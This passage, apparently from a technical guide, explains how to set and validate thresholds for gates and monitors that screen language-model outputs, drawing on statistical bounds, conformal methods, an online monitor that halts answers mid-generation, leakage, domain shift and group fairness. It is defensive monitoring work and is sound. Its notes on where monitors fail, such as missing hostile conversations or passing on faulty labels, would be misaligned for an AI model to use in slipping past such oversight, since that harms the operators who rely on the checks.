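When users see only what the gate releases, the operator may prefer to limit the share of released outputs that are bad. The gate then uses the highest threshold that meets the limit, because this releases the most. The counts for the clinical filter give these choices:

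| Threshold | Coverage | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100% | 39% |
| 0.833 | 94% | 36% |
| 0.565 | 68% | 30% |
| 0.365 | 38% | 18% |
| 0.206 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.102 | 3% | 8% |

Meeting a limit of 20% requires the threshold of 0.365, which withholds more than 60% of answers. None of the five meets a limit of 5%.

A threshold that only just meets the error limit on labelled data will often exceed it on new data. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested this with a 5% limit on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant commands in 51 languages. Even when each language had its own threshold, chosen on labelled examples in that language, 17 of the 51 exceeded the limit on new examples. Over 200 random splits of the data, the average failure rate was 47%. A rate near half is expected because the method picks the most permissive threshold that passes, where the true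 error rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

Using the English threshold for every language failed in 12 of 51 languages on MASSIVE and in all 15 on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Aiming for 3% when the real limit is 5% gives some protection, and statistical methods can be used to calculate how large the margin needs to be.

### Reviewer capacity

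If every flagged output goes to a person, the number of people may settle the question. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time for each review and C is the reviewers' total time. The six hours of review in the earlier example allow 120 outputs a day, so if the base model writes 1,000, the gate can flag 12% of them.

Reviewers should then take the 120 outputs with the highest scores. As *Auditing the Judge* (2026) observes, only the order of the scores matters for this choice, so calibration is unnecessary. A live system can't wait until evening to see which outputs rank highest, but it can use a threshold that 12% of recent outputs exceeded. On a day with 1,300 outputs, that threshold would flag about 156, which would take almost eight hours to review. Reviewers would have to skip some or hurry, and would miss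 more errors either way.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how many errors a fixed amount of review would catch in three open models' answers to FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The methods for choosing answers to review included a linear probe on hidden states and a light classifier. The classifier used three summaries of token log-probabilities and the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers that reviewers would see. That model got about 30% of the questions wrong.

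| Answers reviewed | Random choice | Light classifier | Probe | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 38% | 45% | 66% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 58% | nearly 100% |

The light classifier directs reviewers to about twice as many errors as random choice does. It also caught 38% of errors at a review rate of 20% with the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But it helped little or not at all with confident errors, meaning wrong answers that the model repeated in all eight extra attempts. Reviewing 20% of answers caught 11% to 25% of those, depending on the model, compared with 20% for random choice. The probe caught 26% to 40%.

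The riskiest output is not always the best use of a reviewer's time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

review value = risk × ease of correction × severity / review time.

Suppose two answers are equally severe and take equally long to review. One has a risk of 0.9, but a reviewer could correct it only one time in ten, so its value is 0.09. The other has a risk of 0.5 and an obvious correction, such as copying the right figure from a table, so its value is 0.5.

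Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost all the answers chosen by either ranking were wrong. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that someone could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 102 when ranking by review value.

Fixed rules rather than real reviewers determined which errors were correctable. The review-value ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. The measure also does not count the benefit of withholding a wrong answer. If reviewers may reject bad answers instead of correcting them, ranking by risk is better unless the errors differ greatly in severity.

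### When bad outputs are rarer

The fall in precision from 67% to 15% in the first worked example follows from a general formula. If π is the share of bad outputs, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The next table applies this to three of the clinical filter's thresholds, assuming that recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

| Share of bad outputs | Precision at 0.833 | Precision at 0.565 | Precision at 0.365 |
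|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (test data) | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If clinicians mostly rated answers that annoyed them, the true rejection rate is lower than 39%, and the filter's precision is lower than measured in the test. For example, if only 50 of 1,000 answers were bad, the 0.365 threshold would flag 41 of them along with 458 good ones.

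The best threshold changes too. When 5% of outputs are bad and both kinds of error count equally, all five thresholds do worse than releasing everything. Even 0.833 would make about 54 errors per 1,000 answers, compared with 50 for releasing everything. If releasing a bad answer counts five times as much as blocking a good one, 0.833 replaces 0.206 as the best of the five.

The correction for balanced class weights described earlier is a special case of a formula that Elkan gives for adjusting a calibrated score when only the share of bad outputs has changed, from π to π′:

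new odds = old odds × (π′ / (1 − π′)) / (π / (1 − π)).

If the share falls from 39% to 5%, a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.075. The operator can adjust every score or keep the old scores and raise the threshold. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold would go from 0.5 to about 0.92. The formula holds only if good and bad outputs each look the same as before. If a new base model makes different kinds of mistakes, the operator needs new labels.

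### How precise is a measured precision?

The clinical filter's precision of 0.88 comes from 22 correct flags out of 25. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, which is impossible at the top. Wilson's formula works better for small samples and for shares near 0 or 1:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.88, n = 25 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.96. At the threshold of 0.365, the filter flagged 263 queries with a precision of 0.52, which has an interval of 0.46 to 0.58. Both intervals assume that the queries are independent, but queries from the same clinician are not, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

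Small counts make projections to other base rates even less certain. The false positive rate of 1.2% at the threshold of 0.833 comes from three errors among 259 good answers, and its interval is 0.4% to 3.3%. With 5% bad outputs and the same recall, precision could therefore be between 0.17 and 0.64, compared with the single estimate of 0.37 in the table.

The choice of threshold is also uncertain. With equal costs, a threshold of 0.565 made only six fewer errors than 0.833, because users rejected 58 of the 110 answers with scores between the two. The interval for that share is 43% to 62%, so 0.833 could easily have made fewer errors on another sample. When two thresholds have such similar error counts, the operator can choose the one that is easier to run, which here is 0.833 because it flags 25 queries instead of 135.

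Measuring a precision of about 0.88 to within five percentage points takes about 160 labelled flags. At the threshold of 0.833, the filter flagged 6% of queries, so a random sample of all queries would need about 2,800 labels, or more than two years of ratings at the hospital's pace. Letting the base model answer a random sample of 160 flagged queries and asking clinicians to rate those answers takes far less work. Estimating recall also requires labels for released answers, because they include the errors the filter missed.

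## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The test in 51 languages showed that a threshold that only just meets a limit on labelled outputs needs a safety margin. Several methods calculate how large that margin must be.

### How much a small sample can show

Suppose a threshold releases 100 calibration outputs and none is bad. If the true error rate among released outputs were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)^100. This chance is 5% when p is 2.95%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3%. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 released outputs without an error. In general, the upper limit after n outputs with no errors is about 3/n.

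When the sample contains errors, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound on the true error rate. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. Hoeffding's formula is simpler but gives a looser bound. It adds √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the sample size and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, here 0.05.

| Released outputs | Bad among them | Clopper–Pearson limit | Hoeffding limit |
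|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 12.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 300 | 6 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 5.9% |

The gate in the first worked example would release about 264 of the 300 calibration outputs. Six of those are bad, an error rate of 2.3%, but the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the true error rate is 4.4%.

The choice of formula can determine whether a gate releases anything. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) compares Hoeffding's formula with Clopper–Pearson on seven older open models, using semantic entropy as the score. With a 5% limit on TriviaQA, Hoeffding's formula yielded no acceptable threshold for six of the models in any of 100 random splits of the data. Clopper–Pearson yielded one in at least 96 splits for five of the seven.

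### Why trying many thresholds weakens the bound

Each of these limits has a 5% chance of being too low if the operator chooses a single threshold in advance. If the operator tried 20 thresholds on independent data, the chance that at least one limit was too low would be 64%. Thresholds tried on the same data share most of their outputs, so the chance is smaller. But the operator keeps the most permissive threshold that passes, which favours thresholds that passed by luck.

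Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, tested thresholds set without a margin, choosing the most permissive one with at most 15% errors on the calibration data. On test data, the error rate exceeded 15% in 61% to 72% of splits, depending on the model and dataset. With Clopper–Pearson limits, the error rate exceeded 15% in 1% to 3% of splits, but the share of answers released fell from 56–67% to 35–55%.

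Computing a bound for each threshold may not be enough to guarantee the error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tried 100 thresholds on a set of 1,172 science questions, with a Clopper–Pearson limit for each. The target was at most 10% errors with 95% confidence, but the test error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of splits. The paper attributes this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson formula is valid at any sample size. Likelier causes are the number of thresholds tried and chance variation in the test data.

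The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each gets a δ of 0.25%, and it takes 597 outputs without an error, instead of 299, to show an error rate below 1%.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The operator orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strictest to most permissive, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. An operator with plenty of labels can instead choose one threshold on the tuning set and use the calibration set only to check it.

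Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a fixed list of thresholds with Bonferroni's correction. But in their experiments they drop the correction, test every calibration score as a threshold, and keep the most permissive one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. The proof doesn't cover that procedure. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and a 5% limit on the error rate, the procedure found a threshold in 14 of 100 splits. The released answers in those splits had an average error rate of 5.5%.

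### Conformal Alignment step by step

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, avoid testing thresholds one by one. Conformal methods compare a new output's score with the scores of labelled outputs, and this one decides on a whole batch of new outputs together. In the terms used here, where a high score means that an output is probably bad, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled outputs into a training set and a calibration set.
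2. Train a light classifier, such as a random forest, on the training set.
3. Score the calibration outputs and the m new outputs.
4. Give each new output a conformal p-value: p = (1 + number of bad calibration outputs with the same or a lower score) / (number of calibration outputs + 1).
5. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, where α is the chosen limit. Release the first k outputs.

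A small p-value means that few bad calibration outputs looked as safe as this one. The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once. With 99 calibration outputs, five new outputs and a 10% limit, the calculation might look like this:

| New output | Bad calibration outputs that look at least as safe | p-value | Limit for this rank | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
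| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | yes |
| 4 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | no |
| 5 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | no |

The p-value of 0.04 is a cautious estimate of the share of all outputs that are bad but look at least as safe as the third. Among five new outputs, the estimated number of such outputs is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. Releasing three outputs gives an estimated bad share of 0.2/3, or 6.7%. Releasing a fourth would raise it to 0.5/4, or 12.5%, which is above the limit.

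Gui and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate, the expected share of released outputs that are bad, is at most α. The proof requires the calibration outputs and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. The limit applies to the average over many batches, so a single batch can exceed it. One bad output in this batch of three would make the share 33%.

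Batch size also affects what the procedure releases and what it guarantees. With 99 calibration outputs, no p-value can be below 0.01. In a batch of 500 with a 5% limit, the kth smallest p-value must be at most 0.0001k, so the procedure releases at least 100 outputs or none. If outputs arrive one at a time, it releases each output whose p-value is at most α. The guarantee then limits bad released outputs as a share of all outputs, which is the smaller of the two error rates distinguished earlier. A base model that is wrong 10% of the time meets a 10% limit on this rate without a gate. The method is therefore better suited to batch jobs, such as processing invoices overnight, than to chat.

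### Results on questions and X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA and CoQA with two older models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. They generated 20 answers to each question and computed features such as semantic entropy, word overlap between the answers, and the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. They used 500 new questions in each test and repeated each test 500 times.

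Gui and colleagues' method kept the false discovery rate within every limit they tried. With a 5% limit on TriviaQA, it released about half of LLaMA's good answers but hardly any of OPT's. OPT was wrong about half the time and LLaMA about a quarter. For comparison, they tried releasing every answer that the model gave at least a 95% probability of being true. That rule exceeded the 5% limit and still released fewer good answers.

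The paper reports similar results when the classifier is trained with logistic regression, a random forest or XGBoost, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer a forest to logistic regression. It shows the comparison only in plots and doesn't rank the methods. Some plots name the third method as XGBRF, the XGBoost library's own version of a random forest, so the comparison may not include boosting at all.

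Gui and colleagues found that about 500 labelled outputs were enough, using 100 to tune the features, 250 for training and 150 for calibration. With 2,000, the filter released slightly more good answers, mainly at strict limits, and its results varied less.

The radiology test used a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. An automatic labeller converted each report into 14 yes-or-no findings, and a report counted as good if at least 12 matched those in a radiologist's report. The method again stayed within its limits, and 500 labels were again enough, but it released a smaller share of the good reports than in the question-answering tests.

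The guarantee applies to these labels, which can differ from the truth. A report with two wrong findings counted as good. The TriviaQA test labeled answers using ROUGE-L, which marked the correct answer "Kit Kat Klub" as wrong because the reference was "KitKat". The method released that answer, and it counted as an error.

### Limits on the released error rate

The false discovery rate counts a batch with no released outputs as having no errors, so it can understate the share of bad outputs that users see. Suppose half of all batches release nothing and the other half release ten outputs each, two of them bad. The false discovery rate is 10%, but 20% of the outputs that users see are bad. Several papers from 2026 instead limit the expected number of bad released outputs divided by the expected number released, which they call the selection-conditioned error rate. In this example, it is 20%.

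With a 20% limit on the share of released outputs that are bad, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) chooses the most permissive threshold for which (bad released outputs + 1) / all released outputs ≤ 20% on the calibration set. This ratio can rise and fall many times as the threshold loosens, so LEC may choose a threshold that passes only by luck.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which this happens. With 25 calibration outputs and a 20% limit, LEC's exact error rate was 20.8%, a small excess but enough to disprove the guarantee.

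Lin and Dong's method requires enough surplus at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. Its guarantee holds only on average and only as the calibration set grows very large. With a 15% limit and 1,000 calibration outputs, they report that it released 46.2% of answers on CoQA and exceeded the limit in 13% of splits. With 100 calibration outputs, it exceeded the limit in 26%.

It is unclear how the printed rule could give these results. At the strictest threshold, one good answer adds only 0.15 to the surplus, but the rule still requires a surplus of about 0.85. Unless at least six answers tie for the best score, no threshold passes and the system releases nothing. The paper also reports that LEC exceeded the limit in 25.5% of CoQA splits, while a nearly identical rule with almost the same safety margin did so in 65%. The results for Lin and Dong's own method are therefore weak evidence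 until someone reproduces them.

Wang and colleagues fix LEC by starting from a strict threshold that they have already shown to be safe, which they call an anchor. Suppose the anchor releases half of all outputs with an 8% error rate and the limit is 20%. Its margin is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.06 per output. With 1,000 calibration outputs, the method may loosen the threshold to release up to about 1,000 × 0.06 / (1 − 0.20) = 75 more of them, because the error rate would stay within the limit even if all 75 were bad. In practice, the operator has to use a cautious estimate of the margin from a separate labelled set.

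The table gives results for a 20% limit.

| Dataset and model | LEC: released | LEC: error rate | Anchored method: released | Anchored method: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | almost 100% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 10.4% | 92.8% | 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

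On CommonsenseQA, the anchored method withheld more than a fifth of the answers even though releasing all of them would have met the limit. The choice of anchor caused much of this withholding. When Wang and colleagues used the most permissive anchor they could show to be safe, the method released 99.97% of the answers.

Learn then Test, an older method that tests thresholds statistically before choosing one, released more answers than the anchored method in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee applies to the threshold chosen. A Clopper–Pearson limit with fixed-sequence testing is a method of the same type and is the better default for an ordinary gate for now.

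### Stopping an answer in progress

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to answers that the model is still generating. After each step, a separate verifier model estimates how likely the answer is to be safe or correct, and the system stops the answer the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. Conformal risk control (CRC) sets the threshold, and the news summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* calls the system CRC Monitor.

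The calibration needs only the lowest estimate in each answer, because that decides whether the system would ever have stopped it. The operator takes n good calibration answers and picks the highest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable share of good answers stopped. With 99 good answers and an ε of 5%, four false alarms are allowed. A higher threshold can only add false alarms, so this calculation needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried. The same formula can tighten an ordinary false positive budget. The earlier example allowed 13 false alarms among 270 good outputs at a 5% limit, and this formula allows 12.

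The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. With four false alarms among 99 good answers, the true false alarm rate would average 5% but exceed 5% for about 44% of calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence. For a 5% limit, 99 good answers and 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is related to the bound they use, would allow only one false alarm. Either version can limit missed bad answers instead if it is calibrated on bad answers, but an operator usually has far fewer of those.

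*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* compares the monitor with e-valuator, which combines the evidence from all the steps so far. The paper gives approximate results at a 20% false alarm limit. The last two columns show how much of the answer or conversation had passed, on average, when a correct alarm came.

| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC Monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
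|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful answers (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Hostile conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

CRC Monitor's early alarms on hostile conversations may be misleading. The average includes only the cases each monitor caught, and CRC Monitor may have caught mainly the obvious ones. Its verifier for these conversations was the general-purpose Llama Guard. On FineHarm, where nearly every harmful answer triggered an alarm, the verifier had been trained for that dataset.

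Precision still depends on how common bad answers are. Claude solved 90% of the maths problems, and in 1,000 of its solutions the monitor would stop about 75 wrong ones and up to 180 right ones. Mistral solved only 26%, and in 1,000 of its solutions the monitor would stop about 590 wrong ones and up to 52 right ones.

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier with a signal that takes less compute, the lowest of the base model's own token log-probabilities in each step. At a false alarm limit of about 30% on Mistral's solutions, the monitor caught about half of the wrong ones with this signal, compared with more than 90% with the verifier. The guarantee held with both signals.

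### What the guarantees cover

| Method | Rate it limits | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected Clopper–Pearson limit | bad share of released outputs | holds for the chosen threshold with, for example, 95% confidence |
| Conformal Alignment | bad share of each released batch, with empty batches counted as zero | average over calibration sets and batches |
| Wang and colleagues' anchored method | bad released outputs divided by all released outputs | average over calibration sets and outputs, once the anchor has passed its own test |
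| CRC Monitor, standard version | share of good answers stopped | average over calibration sets and answers |

None of these guarantees applies to a single answer. Under a 5% limit, a released answer can still have more than a 5% chance of being bad, because answers just inside the threshold are usually riskier than the rest.

A guarantee on the overall error rate doesn't limit the error rate within each subgroup. If 90% of released answers are easy ones with a 2% error rate and 10% are hard ones with a 40% error rate, the overall rate is 5.8%. Salem and colleagues found that, with a single threshold, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions shifted.

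Salem and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group and divide δ by the number of groups. With five groups and 95% confidence overall, each group needs at least 44 released calibration outputs, with no errors, to show an error rate below 10%. On the science questions, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were released fell from 84.9% to 47.8%, and the error rate did not exceed the limit in any of 500 splits. They use the rule of three to infer a failure rate of at most about 0.6%, but the evidence is weaker than that because all the splits reuse the same 1,172 questions. They also correct for the number of groups but not for the 100 thresholds tried in each.

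All the guarantees assume that new outputs resemble the calibration outputs. A new base model, a rewritten prompt or a different group of users can break that assumption, and the change won't show up in the calibration set. In the domain shift experiment by Kamath and colleagues, for example, accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar questions.

Faulty labels affect the guarantee in a similar way. When *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested a related method with 20% of its checker's verdicts randomly reversed, the share of outputs the system acted on fell from 59.8% to 35.0%. The error rate stayed below the limit, but the guarantee applies to the checker's recorded verdicts, even if they are wrong. If a checker consistently accepts wrong dates, the gate can release many of them without exceeding its limit.

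### How a useless score can keep the guarantee

A gate that releases nothing releases no errors, so even a poor classifier can meet any limit on released errors. Gui and colleagues saw this when they trained the classifier on one feature at a time. With OPT-13B and a strict limit, the gate released almost no answers when the classifier used only the number of distinct meanings among the answers, or only the model's rating of its own answer. The false discovery rate and the share of good answers released were both close to zero.

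The few answers a gate releases may still be poor. Suppose the base model is wrong half the time and the score is pure noise. If the gate releases nothing in 90% of batches, and half the answers it releases in the other 10% are wrong, the false discovery rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, counting empty batches as zero. The gate meets a 5% limit even though half the answers users see are wrong.

A useless score can also release everything if the base model's error rate is below the limit, so the operator should compare the gate's coverage with that of a random score at the same limit. If 16% of answers are bad, a random score could release every answer under a 20% limit but almost none under a 10% limit. A gate that releases 60% of answers under the 10% limit is clearly using information in its features.

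## Testing the gate before release and monitoring it afterwards

Every guarantee in the previous section assumes that new outputs resemble the calibration outputs. Before release, an operator can check how much the gate depends on that assumption:

1. Compare the gate with no gate and with a threshold on the best single feature.
2. Test it on outputs newer than any in the training data.
3. Test it on a source that is absent from the training data, such as a new type of document.
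4. In each test, measure recall, the false positive rate and coverage at the chosen threshold as well as AUROC.
5. Run it on live traffic without letting it act, and check what share of outputs it would flag.

In the first test, the gate and the single feature should flag the same share of outputs. For example, a forest and a threshold on the least likely token might each flag 12% of 400 test outputs, with the forest catching 32 of the 40 bad ones and the threshold catching 28. Because both ran on the same outputs, the comparison depends only on the bad outputs that one caught and the other missed. If there were six that only the forest caught and two that only the threshold caught, a difference at least this large would occur 29% of the time between two equally good gates. The operator should therefore keep the simpler gate or label more outputs.

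Testing the gate on the following month's outputs is most useful alongside a random split of the same data. If AUROC is 0.85 with the random split but 0.78 on the later outputs, either the traffic is changing or the random split has leaked information from the training set into the test set.

### Leakage

Leakage makes a gate look better in testing than it will be in use. Keeping all answers to one prompt in the same set, as recommended earlier, doesn't prevent it if other prompts are near-copies. For example, requests for the totals on 50 invoices from one supplier may differ only in the invoice number. If the base model misreads that supplier's layout every time, a forest trained on 40 of the answers can catch the other 10 without learning anything that helps with other suppliers.

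Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) removed them but still found eight pairs of prompts in different sets that differed only in capitalization or spacing. In the second part of their study, they put each cluster of near-duplicates into a single set. An operator can find most such clusters by converting prompts to lower case, replacing every number with the same symbol and grouping the prompts that then match. Finding paraphrases requires comparing embeddings.

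A feature can also leak by revealing which dataset an output came from. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this in RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied sources that covers answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the data task, compared with 52% and 46% on the other two. A rule that flagged every answer on the data task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, then a leading detector, had an AUROC of 0.732 overall, but only 0.395 on the data task, 0.636 on questions and 0.577 on summaries.

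The data task's prompts contain JSON, and a logistic regression on the model's activations identified those prompts perfectly. Any detector that uses activations could therefore have learned to detect JSON. An operator can check for this kind of shortcut by calculating AUROC for each source and by comparing the gate with a classifier trained only on the source's name.

### Sources absent from training

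Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a random forest on the activations. Its AUROC was 0.699 on RAGTruth and 0.503 on SQuAD, which is no better than guessing. The AUROC of a logistic regression fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD.

A detector can fail on a new set of questions even within the same subject. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested hallucination detectors for BioMistral-7B, a medical model, on four sets of medical questions. A detector trained on PubMedQA's artificially generated questions scored 0.954 on that type of question and 0.737 on PubMedQA's human-labelled questions, but 0.499 on MedMCQA, a set of exam questions.

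The result depends on which source the operator leaves out, so the operator should leave out each one in turn. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trained detectors on three datasets and tested them on the fourth. SAPLMA, an older detector, had a macro-F1 of 73.9% when TriviaQA was left out but 56.2% when MMLU was left out.

Some detectors do transfer. The medical classifier CHECK kept its AUROC on a new set of answers, and Liu and colleagues' forests on token probabilities lost little performance between question sets. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states to stop unpromising maths solutions early. A network trained on school problems did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. Both sets contain maths problems whose answers a program can check, so this is a smaller change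 than moving from data extraction to summaries. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) concludes that each new domain needs its own labels and a retrained detector. If the gate does little better than chance on a source held out of training, the operator should send outputs from unfamiliar sources to another check until there are labels for them.

### Does the threshold hold?

As the results for CHECK showed, a threshold can fail on a new source even when the gate still ranks outputs fairly well. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. One of them, Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service Perspective, wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, and 42.3% of those in HateXplain, a set of short social media posts. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.972 to 0.702, but an operator couldn't tell from that drop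 alone that false alarms had become about 13 times as common.

F1 can exaggerate such a failure because it depends on how common bad outputs are. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to science questions were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds taken from domains with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.06 on the commonsense questions. But with so few hallucinations, even a fairly good gate would score low, and flagging every answer would score 0.05. Recall and the false positive rate would be clearer measures of what went wrong.

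A threshold stops close to its target share of outputs when the new data are of the same kind as the data used to set it. Davidov and colleagues split their test data at random into two halves, 20 times for each of five training runs. They set the threshold to stop a given share of solutions in one half, then measured the share it stopped in the other. The average gap was below 1.2 percentage points for both models and both datasets. Chance alone produces gaps of this size. With 1,000 outputs in each half and a target of 10%, the expected average gap is 1.1 points. This result covers the share of outputs stopped, but the error rate among the rest could still change.

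The same arithmetic gives an expected range for the flag rate in the trial on live traffic. If the operator sets the threshold to flag 12% of 300 calibration outputs, the gate should flag between about 8% and 16% of the next 1,000 outputs. If it flags 20%, something has probably changed, and the operator should find out what before letting the gate act.

### Uneven errors across groups

A gate can do well overall while wrongly blocking far more outputs about one group of people. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model to detect toxic comments in Civil Comments. Its AUROC was 0.940 and its error rate was 5.35%. But when Surana paired harmless comments that mentioned Black people with toxic comments that mentioned no group, the harmless comment got the lower toxicity score in only 76% of pairs.

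The error rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for comments that mentioned Black people than for comments that mentioned no group, and 19.9 points higher for comments that mentioned white people. These gaps include both missed toxic comments and false alarms, and they come from only 146 and 276 comments, so the ranking result is better evidence of false alarms.

Withholding the least certain 30% of decisions cut the overall error rate to 0.75%, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points. The classifier gave high confidence scores to many of those errors. Separate thresholds for each group hardly helped either, narrowing that gap by 0.2 points and widening the one for comments about Muslims by 1.9.

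Biased labels can make a gate unfair. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. A gate trained on biased labels looks fair when the test labels have the same bias, so someone who knows the dialect should relabel a sample of the test data.

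Gates that use token probabilities can also work poorly in some languages because the probabilities are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. When the models' chosen answers were ranked by probability, the AUROC for separating right from wrong was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibration that leaves the ranking unchanged can't raise that share. The translated questions were also harder for the models, and confidence ranked answers to the hardest English questions about as badly, so language may not be the only cause.

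Giving every group the same error limit shifts the inequality from error rates to coverage, the share of requests that get answered. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* reports that a system with a separate threshold for each language and a 5% error limit answered 80% of English requests, 14 percentage points more than in the average language. Salem and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the share of answers released to each group as well as the error rate.

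One way to test for uneven errors is to calculate the false positive rate separately for each group on real outputs. This takes more labels than most test sets contain. An operator needs about 500 good outputs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 4.4% and 8.8%.

The second method is to change only the name of the group. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, using 421 sentence templates and seven groups to test four language models as hate speech classifiers. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless text) above 0.95, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

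The differences in false alarms mostly disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group's name. They came from slurs that some groups have reclaimed, which the benchmark includes for only some groups. The swap test thus separates a reaction to the group's name from a reaction to other wording. A reaction to other wording can still do harm, because a gate that blocks reclaimed slurs blocks the people who use them.

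To check whether an output gate treats groups differently, the operator can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, have the base model answer each prompt several times, and compare how often the gate flags good answers for each group. If the quality of the answers also differs between groups, the base model is contributing to the disparity.

### Failures in use

| Change | Sign | First response |
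|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | the average of a feature, or the share flagged, moves away from its value at release | label a sample of the new inputs |
| New base model | scores on stored prompts jump on one date | generate and label new answers, then set the threshold again |
| Missing feature | the share of empty values jumps | switch to a gate trained without the feature |
| Users who adapt | scores bunch just below the threshold, and users rephrase requests after a block | label released outputs with scores near the threshold |

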